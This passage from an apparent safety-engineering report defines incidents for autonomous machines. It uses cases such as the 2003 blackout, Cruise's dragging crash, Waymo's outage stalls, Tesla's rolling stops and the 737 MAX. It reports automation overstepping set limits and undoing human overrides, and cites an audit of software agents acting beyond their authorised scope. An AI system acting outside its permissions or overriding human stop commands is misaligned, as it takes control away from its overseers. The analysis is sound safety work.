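FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms, but their screens still received data, so a determined operator could have found the lines that had gone out of service. After the computers failed, though, some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three, so operators were also seeing older data.

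The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw the wider region, had a separate problem. Its state estimator, the software that combines measurements into a model of the whole grid, stopped giving usable results at about 12:15. The estimator normally ran automatically every five minutes, but an analyst switched this off to correct an error and forgot to switch it back on. The estimator did not fully recover until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

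Lost monitoring was only one cause of the blackout. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy's inadequate tree trimming and poor understanding of its own system's weaknesses. But the operators had about an hour after the first line disconnected to reduce the load on the other lines, and for most of that time they did not know they needed to.

### The half-hour rule

*Event Reporting* (EOP-004-4), a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires grid operators to report some losses of monitoring even if the power stays on. It covers a "complete loss of monitoring or control capability" at a staffed control centre for 30 continuous minutes or more. The centre must report within 24 hours of recognizing that the event met the threshold or by 4 p.m. on its next business day, whichever is later. The same 30-minute threshold applies when staff unexpectedly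 have to evacuate the centre.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a forthcoming revision, EOP-004-5, according to the American Public Power Association. The main change concerns sudden losses of output from solar, wind and battery installations. The *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, mentions clarifications to reporting duties and timing but no change to the monitoring threshold. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) does not include the new version in its August 27 list of standards with future enforcement dates.

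The trigger is easy to apply because a control centre can get the length of an outage from its own records, without anyone having to prove that a line was in danger. The half-hour threshold excludes brief switches to a backup computer.

The word "complete" seriously weakens the rule. FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms for far longer than 30 minutes, but they still had screens with data, so the company could argue that it never completely lost its monitoring capability. The state estimator that failed was also only one of several tools. So the rule might have missed both of these monitoring failures in the 2003 blackout.

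The reporting deadline also has a weakness, because it starts only when the control centre recognises the incident. This is fair to a centre that could not have known earlier, but it also gives a centre that notices less more time to report.

### When lost monitoring becomes an incident

Thirty minutes may be a sensible threshold for a control centre, but it would be absurd for a delivery robot approaching a busy road. As with data age, the limit has to follow from the machine and what it is doing. A loss of observability should count as a safety incident if it meets three conditions:

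1. The people responsible could not tell what the machine was doing, or what condition it was in, from the sources they actually used.
2. The machine continued to operate in a way that could have required them to intervene.
3. The gap lasted longer than the time they could afford to lose and still intervene.

The wording about sources "actually used" covers the FirstEnergy case because the operators there relied on alarms to direct their attention, and data on a screen they had no reason to open did not replace those alarms. A second working link does count as a source if the operator switches to it at once, so losing one of the two links is a maintenance fault rather than a safety incident.

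The longest tolerable gap in monitoring is the time in which a hazard can develop minus the time needed to respond. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s is four seconds from a kerb 6 metres away. If its remote operator needs three seconds to react and stop it, the video can fail for only one second before the operator is too late. In a tank whose level rises by 0.1 percentage points per second, going from 70% to 90% takes 200 seconds, so an operator who needs 80 seconds to close the valve can tolerate a gap of two minutes.

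If a robot stops safely as soon as it loses its link, the outage does not meet the second condition and is a maintenance fault. Missing logs are usually a maintenance fault too, if someone could watch the machine directly. They become an incident when supervisors rely on the logs to notice trouble, as they may in a plant where one engineer reviews the night's records each morning.

Companies have a reason to resist this classification, since investigating a gap with no known incident looks like a poor use of time. But while the robot's video was down, it may have cut off a cyclist, ignored a speed limit or failed to respond to a stop command. None of these would appear in the company's figures, so a fleet with worse monitoring can report fewer incidents. After any gap that meets the test, someone should look for other evidence, such as data stored on the machine, footage from nearby security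 cameras and fresh damage. If they still can't tell what the machine did, they should record the period as unobserved rather than free of incidents.

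## Protective measures that fail when needed

An automatic protective measure can stop working without anyone noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarms did. A bumper, relief valve or emergency brake may sit idle for months and then have to act within a second. Until then, the machine runs just as well even if the device is broken. If the device does not deal with the danger when it is needed, the failure counts as failed mitigation.

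### Five steps to a safe state

A protective measure has to detect a danger, choose a response, carry it out, bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there. It can fail at any of these steps. The table uses the example of a factory robot arm whose protective stop should halt it when a worker enters its work area.

| Step | What should happen | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A scanner registers the worker | The worker is crouching below the scanner's beam |
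| Choose | The controller orders a full stop | The controller takes the worker for a trolley and only slows the arm |
| Carry out | The brakes halt the arm | Worn brakes let the arm swing another half metre |
| Reach a safe state | The arm stands still, clear of the worker | The arm stops with the worker's hand pinned under it |
| Stay there | The arm waits until the worker has left | The scanner loses the worker behind a crate and the arm restarts |

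When a robot arm stops with a worker's hand pinned, the log probably records a successful stop. The scanner detected the worker, the controller ordered a stop and the brakes held, so every part met its specification. But the brakes are now holding the arm against the hand, and the worker would be better off if the arm backed away. The designers assumed that a motionless arm is safe, which may no longer be true once it has touched someone.

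A failed protective measure counts as a safety incident if a danger arose that the measure should have handled, and the measure did not end that danger in time or added a new one. This holds even if the protective routine ran to completion and nobody was hurt. For example, if a robot arm fails to stop and a worker avoids injury by snatching his hand away, the measure still failed. Some measures, such as airbags, only make injuries less severe, and an investigator should judge them by the reduction they were designed to give.

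### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car that Cruise was operating in the next lane. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The main evidence is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's timelines into one. The table gives the main events, timed from the moment the car hit the pedestrian.

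| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound while it is still moving |
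| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest with a wheel on her leg |

The protective response went wrong because the software misjudged where on the car the collision had happened. It estimated the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its laser sensors, which picked up only a raised leg pointing toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car would have made an emergency stop after a front impact, but it was programmed to respond to a side impact by moving to the outermost lane and stopping there, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on.

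Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a failure to classify the woman as a person did not cause the car to pull over. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. A check on the wheels finally stopped the car because one wheel was slipping as her body resisted the movement. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

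The manoeuvre was meant to end in a minimal risk condition, and in a narrow sense it did, because the car came to a stable stop at the side of the road. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily the lowest-risk one. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

Koopman also argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps, so the staff would probably have kept the car still. He suggests that the design may have been a reaction to public criticism of earlier robotaxis that had blocked traffic. Blocking a lane for a few seconds seems a minor problem when a car has hit something that may be a person.

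The braking before the impact is harder to classify. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, but she landed in the lane at that moment, which left no time to detect her. The car responded about half a second later, and earlier braking might have made the impact less severe. Koopman puts more weight on this delay, while Exponent thinks that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. An investigator could record the braking as late, but there is a much stronger case for recording the pullover as a failure. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would not have driven on without finding out what the car had hit.

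Cruise paid for the analysis. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The finding about the pullover is still credible because it counts against Cruise. Cruise says it has updated the software and recalled its vehicles.

Cruise's first two reports to the federal road-safety regulator described the collision but left out the dragging, according to Koopman. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. An incident record should have separate entries for the collision and the protective response. With a single entry, a company can truthfully describe a crash another driver started and omit the harm its own car added afterwards.

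### The stalled robotaxis of December 2025

Two years after Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, Waymo robotaxis in the same city stayed still for too long. On December 20, 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights. Social media videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

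Waymo gives its own account of the outage in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

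Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If an outage raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Each car is following a sensible rule, but it only works if most of the other cars don't need help at the same time.

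Robotaxis also blocked each other during the outage, according to Stanford CIS, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move. Stanford CIS suggests that this is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Similarly, the safety guidance that Hawkins and colleagues revised in July 2026 still focuses on individual autonomous systems and does not explicitly consider the added implications of several working together.

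Whether a stop is a safe state depends on how long the car will have to stay there. Waiting at a junction for ten seconds is a sensible precaution, but a car that stays for 15 minutes may block an ambulance. A stop should count as failed mitigation if it lasts long enough to create a new hazard, such as a blocked emergency route. If it only delays other drivers, it is a service problem. Waymo's account gives no figures for the delays, so we can't tell from it how many of the December stops would count as failed mitigation. Waymo also attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage and the number of disabled lights.

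If a shared queue causes many stops, the company should record one incident and list every car involved, since separate entries would hide the common cause. The law may also require the company to report immobilised vehicles, as it does in California. If a car does not stop when a person orders it to, that is an override failure instead.

A larger emergency could produce a much longer queue. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

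### How to record the four cases

A protective measure can work when needed, fail when needed, be found not working before it is needed, or be missing from the machine. These cases need different records.

| Case | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked when called on | The planner misses a child and the bumper stops the robot | A successful demand, and a near miss if the normal controls had failed |
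| Failed when called on | The bumper triggers but the brakes do not engage | A safety incident (failed mitigation), with or without harm |
| Found dead in time | A monthly test shows that the arm's protective stop does not work | A safety incident (hidden failure), if the arm had been running without other protection |
| Never fitted | The arm has no protective stop, although its risk assessment called for one | A design deficiency, and a failed mitigation once the danger arises |

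A demand is an occasion on which a protective measure has to act. Demands that the measure meets successfully are worth recording because they show how often the normal controls fail and make it possible to calculate the measure's failure rate. Three failures a year would be alarming in a measure that had to act 10 times, but less so in one that had to act 10,000 times. A simple counter is enough for a bumper that routinely stops a robot when it touches bags or ankles.

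A stop function that a test finds is not working also counts, but it should be recorded separately from failures on demand. If a company combined the two, more careful testing could make its record look worse. If a second stop was working and covered the same area, the failed one is a maintenance fault.

A protective measure should count as absent only if a standard, the design or the company's own risk assessment called for it, or if someone removed it or switched it off, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking. This limit is needed because after almost any accident someone can think of a device that would have prevented it. If a missing measure has not yet led to danger, one entry for the design is enough, even if a thousand machines share it.

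### Hidden failure and the probability of failure on demand

A hidden failure in a protective measure stays undetected until someone tests the measure or a dangerous situation requires it to work. Engineers express the risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the measure will not work when it is needed.

Suppose the arm's protective stop has a dangerous-failure rate of 2 in a million per hour, and a technician tests it once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that the stop fails during the year is 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 1.75%. The failure is about equally likely to occur at any time between tests, so on average a failed stop has been dead for half the interval when the technician finds it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

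failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.9%

The stop is unavailable for about 77 hours in an average year, or 0.9% of the time. If a company has 1,000 arms and each stop has to act once a year, about nine stops will fail each year. Monthly tests would reduce the unavailability to about 0.07%.

The formula applies when failures are rare and occur at a steady rate, repairs are quick, and the test finds every fault. The last condition often does not hold. For example, a technician who checks the stop by pressing a test button will not discover that the scanner's lens is dirty. If the yearly test misses 10% of faults, and those stay hidden until the company replaces the stop after ten years, the average rises to about 1.7%.

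Frequent demands on a protective measure expose its faults sooner. A bumper that triggers fifty times a day won't stay broken unnoticed for months. The next contact will reveal the fault, but that contact may be with a child.

Learned components fit the formula poorly because they do not wear out as brakes do. A detector that fails to recognize people lying under a car will fail on the day of delivery and five years later. Its probability of failure on demand is the share of dangerous situations it misses, and more frequent tests won't lower that share unless they lead to a better detector. If a detector misses 2% of the people it should find and the hardware behind it is broken 0.9% of the time, the whole measure fails on about 2.9% of demands. A brake test would not have revealed the problem with Cruise's pullover, because the hardware was working.

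A company could instead estimate the figure from real demands, but it would need many of them. Even 50 demands without a failure are consistent with a true failure probability of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. To show that the figure is below 0.9%, the company would need well over 300 demands in a row without a failure. Few machines face that many real dangers, so the company has to combine its record of successful demands with tests.

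### Counting without harm in process plants and nuclear power

Process plants already count the times a safety system has to act. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, a guide to process-safety indicators, has a category for these "demands", such as an automatic shutdown. As with AIChE's "near-miss incident", an event can count even if the protection worked and nobody was hurt.

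The US nuclear rule goes further because it also covers protection that nobody had to use. Under eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, in the text current on July 16, 2026, a plant has 60 days from discovery to report events that include:

- a manual or automatic actuation of a listed safety system, such as a reactor shutdown or emergency cooling, with exceptions for planned sequences and some false actuations;
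- any event or condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems needed to shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control a radioactive release or limit the consequences of an accident;
- a single cause that disabled two independent channels of one such system, or at least one channel in each of several systems.

The wording "could have prevented" allows the rule to cover a failed pump even if no emergency has required it. The rule also lists design inadequacies among the possible causes, so it can cover a measure that would never have worked.

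To limit the number of reports, a plant need not report the failure of an individual component under the "could have prevented" clause if redundant equipment in the same system was available to do the job. Suppose the robot arm had two independent stops, each with the failure rate above and a yearly test. The chance that both have failed averages (failure rate × test interval)² / 3, or about 0.01%. But if one failure in twenty disables both stops, perhaps because they received the same faulty software update, the chance rises to about 0.05%. It therefore makes sense to exempt single failures but still require reports of shared causes.

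The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a similar compromise for another clause, a proposed criterion for component failures. According to Federal Register (2000), critics objected that plants would have to screen every failure and file many reports of little safety significance. The NRC kept the criterion but limited it to single causes that could have defeated a safety function in two or more channels in different systems.

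A parallel rule in eCFR, for reactors licensed under a separate set of regulations, Part 53, exempts a component failure if "any other equipment" could have performed the function, even equipment outside the failed component's system. Under a similar exemption, a robot maker could argue that a failed protective stop needs no report because the arm's ordinary controller could also have stopped the arm. But the protective stop exists for occasions when that controller is wrong, so a definition for robots should require the backup to be independent of whatever caused the danger.

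These rules may change. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations, including safety oversight. In a separate rulemaking, it proposes to drop some of the immediate notifications required for events that are not emergencies.

Nuclear event reports must also state how the plant discovered each failure, what other equipment could have done the same job, and whether similar events have happened there before. A robot company could record the same facts, along with the date of the last successful test. The date is needed because a count of failures does not show how long the machines ran unprotected. At the failure rate above, a company with 1,000 arms will find about 17 or 18 failed stops a year whether it tests monthly or yearly. On average, each will have been broken for about two weeks if tests are monthly and about six months if they are yearly. A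 company that never tests its stops will find no failures until someone gets hurt, so the record also needs to include the number of tests.

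## Operation outside permitted limits

Policy bypass occurs when a machine operates outside a limit or permission that people have set for it. A company that skips the monthly test of a robot arm's protective stop breaks its own rule, but this is not policy bypass if the arm has stayed within its limits.

A hospital delivery robot might have a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a maximum pushing force and a list of wards it may not enter. Its operational design domain might exclude wet floors, and a nurse might have to approve each trip through the emergency department. A self-driving car has the same kinds of limits and must also obey traffic law.

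Some of these limits protect people, while others are for budgeting or record-keeping. A limit's wording does not always show its purpose, so an investigator has to find out why it exists. For example, a rule against deliveries after 10 p.m. may exist because the robot's cameras work poorly in dim corridors, or because the cleaners need the lifts.

One way to sort limits is by what engineers would have to recheck if a limit were removed. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a manufacturer to get approval before it adds a type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph or drops a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog. The manufacturer must update its safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and most manufacturers must also test for at least 25,000 miles. To change a contact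 name, a manufacturer only has to notify the department. The sorting is imperfect, since moving a service from Tuesday to Wednesday needs the same approval as adding night driving.

### How a machine gets past a limit

Suppose the hospital closes a ward and the robot drives in anyway. Perhaps nobody entered the closure in the robot's map, so the software had no limit to enforce. Perhaps the software checked planned routes for closures, but this trip came from a manual command that bypassed the check. Or the robot's position estimate may have been off by three metres, so the software treated the ward as the corridor.

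An exception can be so wide that the limit has little effect, as when robots may cross closed wards for urgent deliveries and staff mark half of all deliveries as urgent. A robot may breach a ward closure because someone deliberately gave it false information, or because its designers decided that closures did not matter for robots. The record should start with the breach, whatever its cause.

A check protects people only if every command has to pass through it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reported incidents in which software agents acted or tried to act outside their authorised scope, and found that in 20 of them the environment let an out-of-scope action take effect.

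A check can also cause a crash by wrongly detecting a breach. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes a Pony.ai test vehicle that hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, found that a diagnostic function could have mistaken a trivial rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. A check that can shut down a moving car's driving system therefore needs a safe way to stop the car.

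### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla gave some cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software a feature called "rolling stop". According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car with this feature could pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without first coming to a complete stop. It did so only if seven conditions held:

- the feature was on in the car's settings;
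- the intersection was an all-way stop;
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, and on January 20 it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. It disabled the feature through a software update. Although the software was working as designed and Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths, its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the problem a defect related to motor vehicle safety.

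The argument that a slow roll through an empty intersection endangers nobody depends on the car correctly detecting that the intersection is empty. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, it would wrongly treat the fifth condition as met and roll through. A full stop reduces this risk by giving the driver and the software more time to notice the cyclist.

One entry for the design, with the number of cars and the dates, is enough, as it is for a protective measure that was never fitted. The decision to disable the feature came fifteen months after its release.

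A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software under pressure from regulators, as Fortune (2023) reported. The cars could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely at stop signs, and exceed speed limits. A car that rolls through a stop sign poses the same danger to a cyclist at the intersection whether it does so by design or by mistake.

### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

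On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented cases in which vehicles drove directly into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

NHTSA described this inability as a "functional insufficiency", meaning the design is inadequate even if no part has broken. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Without citing a crash, the agency argued that every second matters when responders are answering a call, and noted that human drivers who impede them face fines and even jail.

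Driving past cones into a closed street is a policy bypass because the cones mark a limit that the car has misread or ignored. Failing to move aside for an ambulance is both a policy bypass, because it breaks a traffic rule, and an unsafe actuation, because the car doesn't take an action needed for safety.

The letter is a call to action and has no binding force, according to an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq (2026). NHTSA named no company and set no performance standard. It asked developers to present solutions at meetings it would schedule by the end of July, and warned that it would continue to use its enforcement powers. The letter establishes that interference happens repeatedly, but not how often, because it gives no number of cases or miles driven.

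Later that month, NHTSA announced a public docket for new guidance that will cover interactions with responders. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would let officials order driverless vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours. Companies would have to comply within two minutes and could face civil penalties for violations.

### California's notices and avoidance zones

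In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. Police could not issue a ticket because state traffic law applied only to human drivers, according to AutoSpies.

Since July 1, 2026, California DMV rules have allowed an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, even if there was no crash. The officer confirms that the automated system was engaged and records the alleged violation, time, place and licence plate. The manufacturer must send the notice or information about the incident to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reasonably believed that the car's driving posed a danger to others and marked the notice for priority review.

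The notice carries no specified penalty, and California Assembly staff found it unclear what the department would do with a notice. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car and does not have to send the department a copy, so the department may rely on the company to pass it on. The number of notices also depends on how many police officers are watching, which makes it a poor measure of how often the cars break the law.

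The department now has more ways to respond. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The department can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person in the car. It can also demand information about a car that left its operational design domain, beyond the data that companies must regularly report.

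Emergency officials can now also declare an avoidance zone, for example around a fire. They send the manufacturer a message that specifies the zone's area and duration. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the zone.

The duty to direct the fleet is weaker than a ban on driving in the zone. An earlier draft, visible in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, prohibited driverless cars from operating there. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department replaced the ban with this duty after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute. But in its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department told the public that cars may not enter the zone and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or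 suspension.

The difference matters if a company sends the direction after 90 seconds but one car stays beside the fire. The company can argue it did what the regulation required. For an incident record, the car's position matters more than the time of the message, because a car in the wrong place can block a hose or an ambulance even after the company has sent the direction. A car travelling at 25 mph also covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could reach the fire before the direction is due.

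### Is every breach a safety incident?

California's approach suggests a simple definition in which every breach of a limit is a safety incident. Many limits are a number or a line on a map, so an investigator can often establish a breach without guessing what might have happened. Investigators could also find a faulty map the first time a robot drove into a closed ward, rather than after it hit a patient.

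Many breaches of permitted limits do not indicate a safety problem. If a hospital robot makes a delivery for a department that has not paid for the service, the breach is a billing matter. Similarly, California's former disengagement reports covered every deactivation of a test car's automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The California DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

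Counting every breach would also penalize caution, as a strict requirement for evidence can. Suppose a hospital's risk assessment allows its robots to move at 1.5 m/s, but the hospital limits them to 1.2 m/s out of courtesy to visitors. It would record more breaches than a hospital that kept the higher limit.

Sometimes breaking a rule is the safest choice. Suppose a child steps into the road 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s. If the car takes 0.4 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 13 metres to stop. The software detects that the oncoming lane is clear and steers across a solid centre line. California's rules allow this because they require compliance with traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. If the child had been 20 metres away, the car could have stopped in its own lane, and crossing the line would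 not have been necessary.

A car can also cause harm without clearly breaking a rule. According to the California Assembly, NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard when they should not have, which led to several rear-end collisions. The agency closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise issued a software recall. A record limited to rule breaches could have left out those collisions, although they fit the definition of unsafe actuation.

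A breach should count as a safety incident if the limit was a safety barrier and crossing it removed protection that someone could realistically have needed. A limit is a safety barrier if the design, the risk assessment or the law relies on it to prevent a danger or keep the danger away from people, property or the environment.

Suppose the hospital robot's scanner can detect a person coming out of a doorway only when they are 1.2 metres away. With the same delay and brakes as Or's warehouse robot, it needs 1.08 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s and 1.10 metres from 1.52 m/s, so it can stop in time at either speed. From 1.8 m/s it needs 1.46 metres and could hit the person. As in Or's half-hidden aisle, the trip at 1.8 m/s is an incident even if the corridor happens to be empty. If staff had locked the corridor and checked that nobody was inside, nobody could have needed the speed limit's protection,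 and the breach would be a maintenance fault.

| Event | Was a safety barrier crossed? | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers to a department that has not paid | No, the limit concerns billing | An administrative breach |
| The robot drives at 1.52 m/s in an open corridor | Yes, but it can still stop in time | A maintenance fault |
| The robot drives at 1.8 m/s in an open corridor | Yes | A safety incident (policy bypass) |
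| A car enters an avoidance zone while firefighters are at work | Yes | A safety incident (policy bypass), even if it blocks nobody |
| A car crosses a centre line because it cannot brake in time for a child | Yes, but it had no safer option | A near miss, with the crossing noted as justified |
| A car brakes hard for no reason and another car hits it from behind | No clear limit applied | A safety incident (unsafe actuation) |

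If the car crossed the centre line without checking for oncoming traffic, the crossing counts as a policy bypass even though it saved the child, because a lucky outcome does not justify a breach. The company should also log every use of an exception. If its cars cross centre lines to avoid danger 200 times a month, either the exception is too broad or the cars keep getting into situations they should avoid.

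The test depends on knowing why a limit exists, and after a breach a company may prefer to call the limit administrative. Engineers should therefore record the purpose of each limit when they set it. If they did not, an investigator should treat the limit as a safety barrier until the company shows that the limit protects nobody.

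## Human overrides that do not take effect

A person may still be able to stop a machine after its software crosses a limit or misses a danger. Override failure occurs when someone tries to stop or correct the machine and the attempt does not take effect in time. It can be hard to tell apart from an operator's mistake, because in both cases a person was supposed to prevent the harm and didn't.

### From noticing a danger to controlling the machine

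An override takes seven steps. In the table, a remote operator supervises a driverless shuttle over a video link.

| Step | What should happen | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees a cyclist in the shuttle's path | Glare hides the cyclist on the screen |
| Decide | The operator decides to stop the shuttle | The operator assumes that it will brake by itself |
| Issue the command | The operator presses the stop button | Company rules require a supervisor's approval first |
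| Transmit it | The command reaches the shuttle | The radio link drops the message |
| Give it priority | The command replaces the planner's own plan | The software treats the command as advice and drives on |
| Change the physical state | The brakes stop the shuttle | Worn brakes barely slow it |
| Stay in control | The shuttle stands still until the operator releases it | The planner finds the road clear and drives off again |

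A failure at either of the first two steps is not an override failure, because nobody has yet tried to stop the shuttle. Waiting for approval does count as one, because the operator wants to stop the shuttle and the company has made the supervisor's consent part of the override. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) calls this a procedural delay, in which someone correctly sees the need to act but the organisation's decision process delays the action until it is too late.

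Whether a human override takes priority over the automation is partly a design choice. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote employees make recommendations that the car's software can accept or reject, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. That is reasonable for advice about a route, since the car has fresher sensor data than a person watching a video. But if a remote employee uses the same channel to warn that someone is under the car, and the software rejects the warning, the outcome is no better than if the message had been lost. A fleet that relies on recommendations therefore also needs a stop command that the software cannot reject.

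### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two accidents involving Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners show that an override can work repeatedly and still fail to prevent a crash. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The automation was conventional software with fixed rules, not AI.

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer on the tail when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle, and that sensor gave false readings in both accidents. Indonesia's official report on the Lion Air crash lists reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

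Boeing 737 MAX pilots could use electric switches on their control wheels to interrupt MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the nose down, and move the stabilizer back. But if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could push the nose down again. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. A log that recorded only whether each command reached the stabilizer would list more than 20 successful overrides, even though none of them gave the crew lasting control.

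Pulling back hard on the control column, another natural reaction, failed too. On earlier 737s, this stopped the automatic system from moving the stabilizer nose-down, but Boeing had disabled that function whenever MCAS was active. The Lion Air crew's manual did not describe MCAS.

The crews had a stronger override, a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer's motor. A different crew had used the switches on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before and landed safely, but the accident crew did not use them. The Ethiopian crew used them, but then had to turn the stabilizer back with a hand wheel, which was too hard to move at the aircraft's high speed. Flight data indicate that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately address the crew's performance, which included leaving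 the engines at high thrust.

How well the crew flew matters to the cause of the accident, but the override failed either way, because the pilots gave the right command and the automation undid it. In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time they show a steep angle, and can't move the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counter with the control column alone.

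Learned software could take control back for much the same reason. If a planner wrongly classifies the road as clear, stopping the shuttle does not correct the error, and the planner will drive on as soon as it regains control. A stop should therefore hold until a person deliberately releases it. If the machine undoes the same command 20 times in a few minutes, an investigator should record one incident and note the number of attempts.

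### A time budget for stopping

An override can also fail because its steps take too long, even when every part works. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s².

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and decide | 1.5 s | 22.5 m |
| Issue the command | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| Transmit it | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Brake to a stop | 3.0 s | 22.5 m |
| Total | 5.3 s | 57 m |

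The shuttle travels 34.5 metres before it starts to brake and needs 57 metres in all to stop. If the hazard is 40 metres away, the override cannot stop the shuttle in time. When the brakes engage, 5.5 metres remain, so the shuttle reaches the hazard at about 13 m/s.

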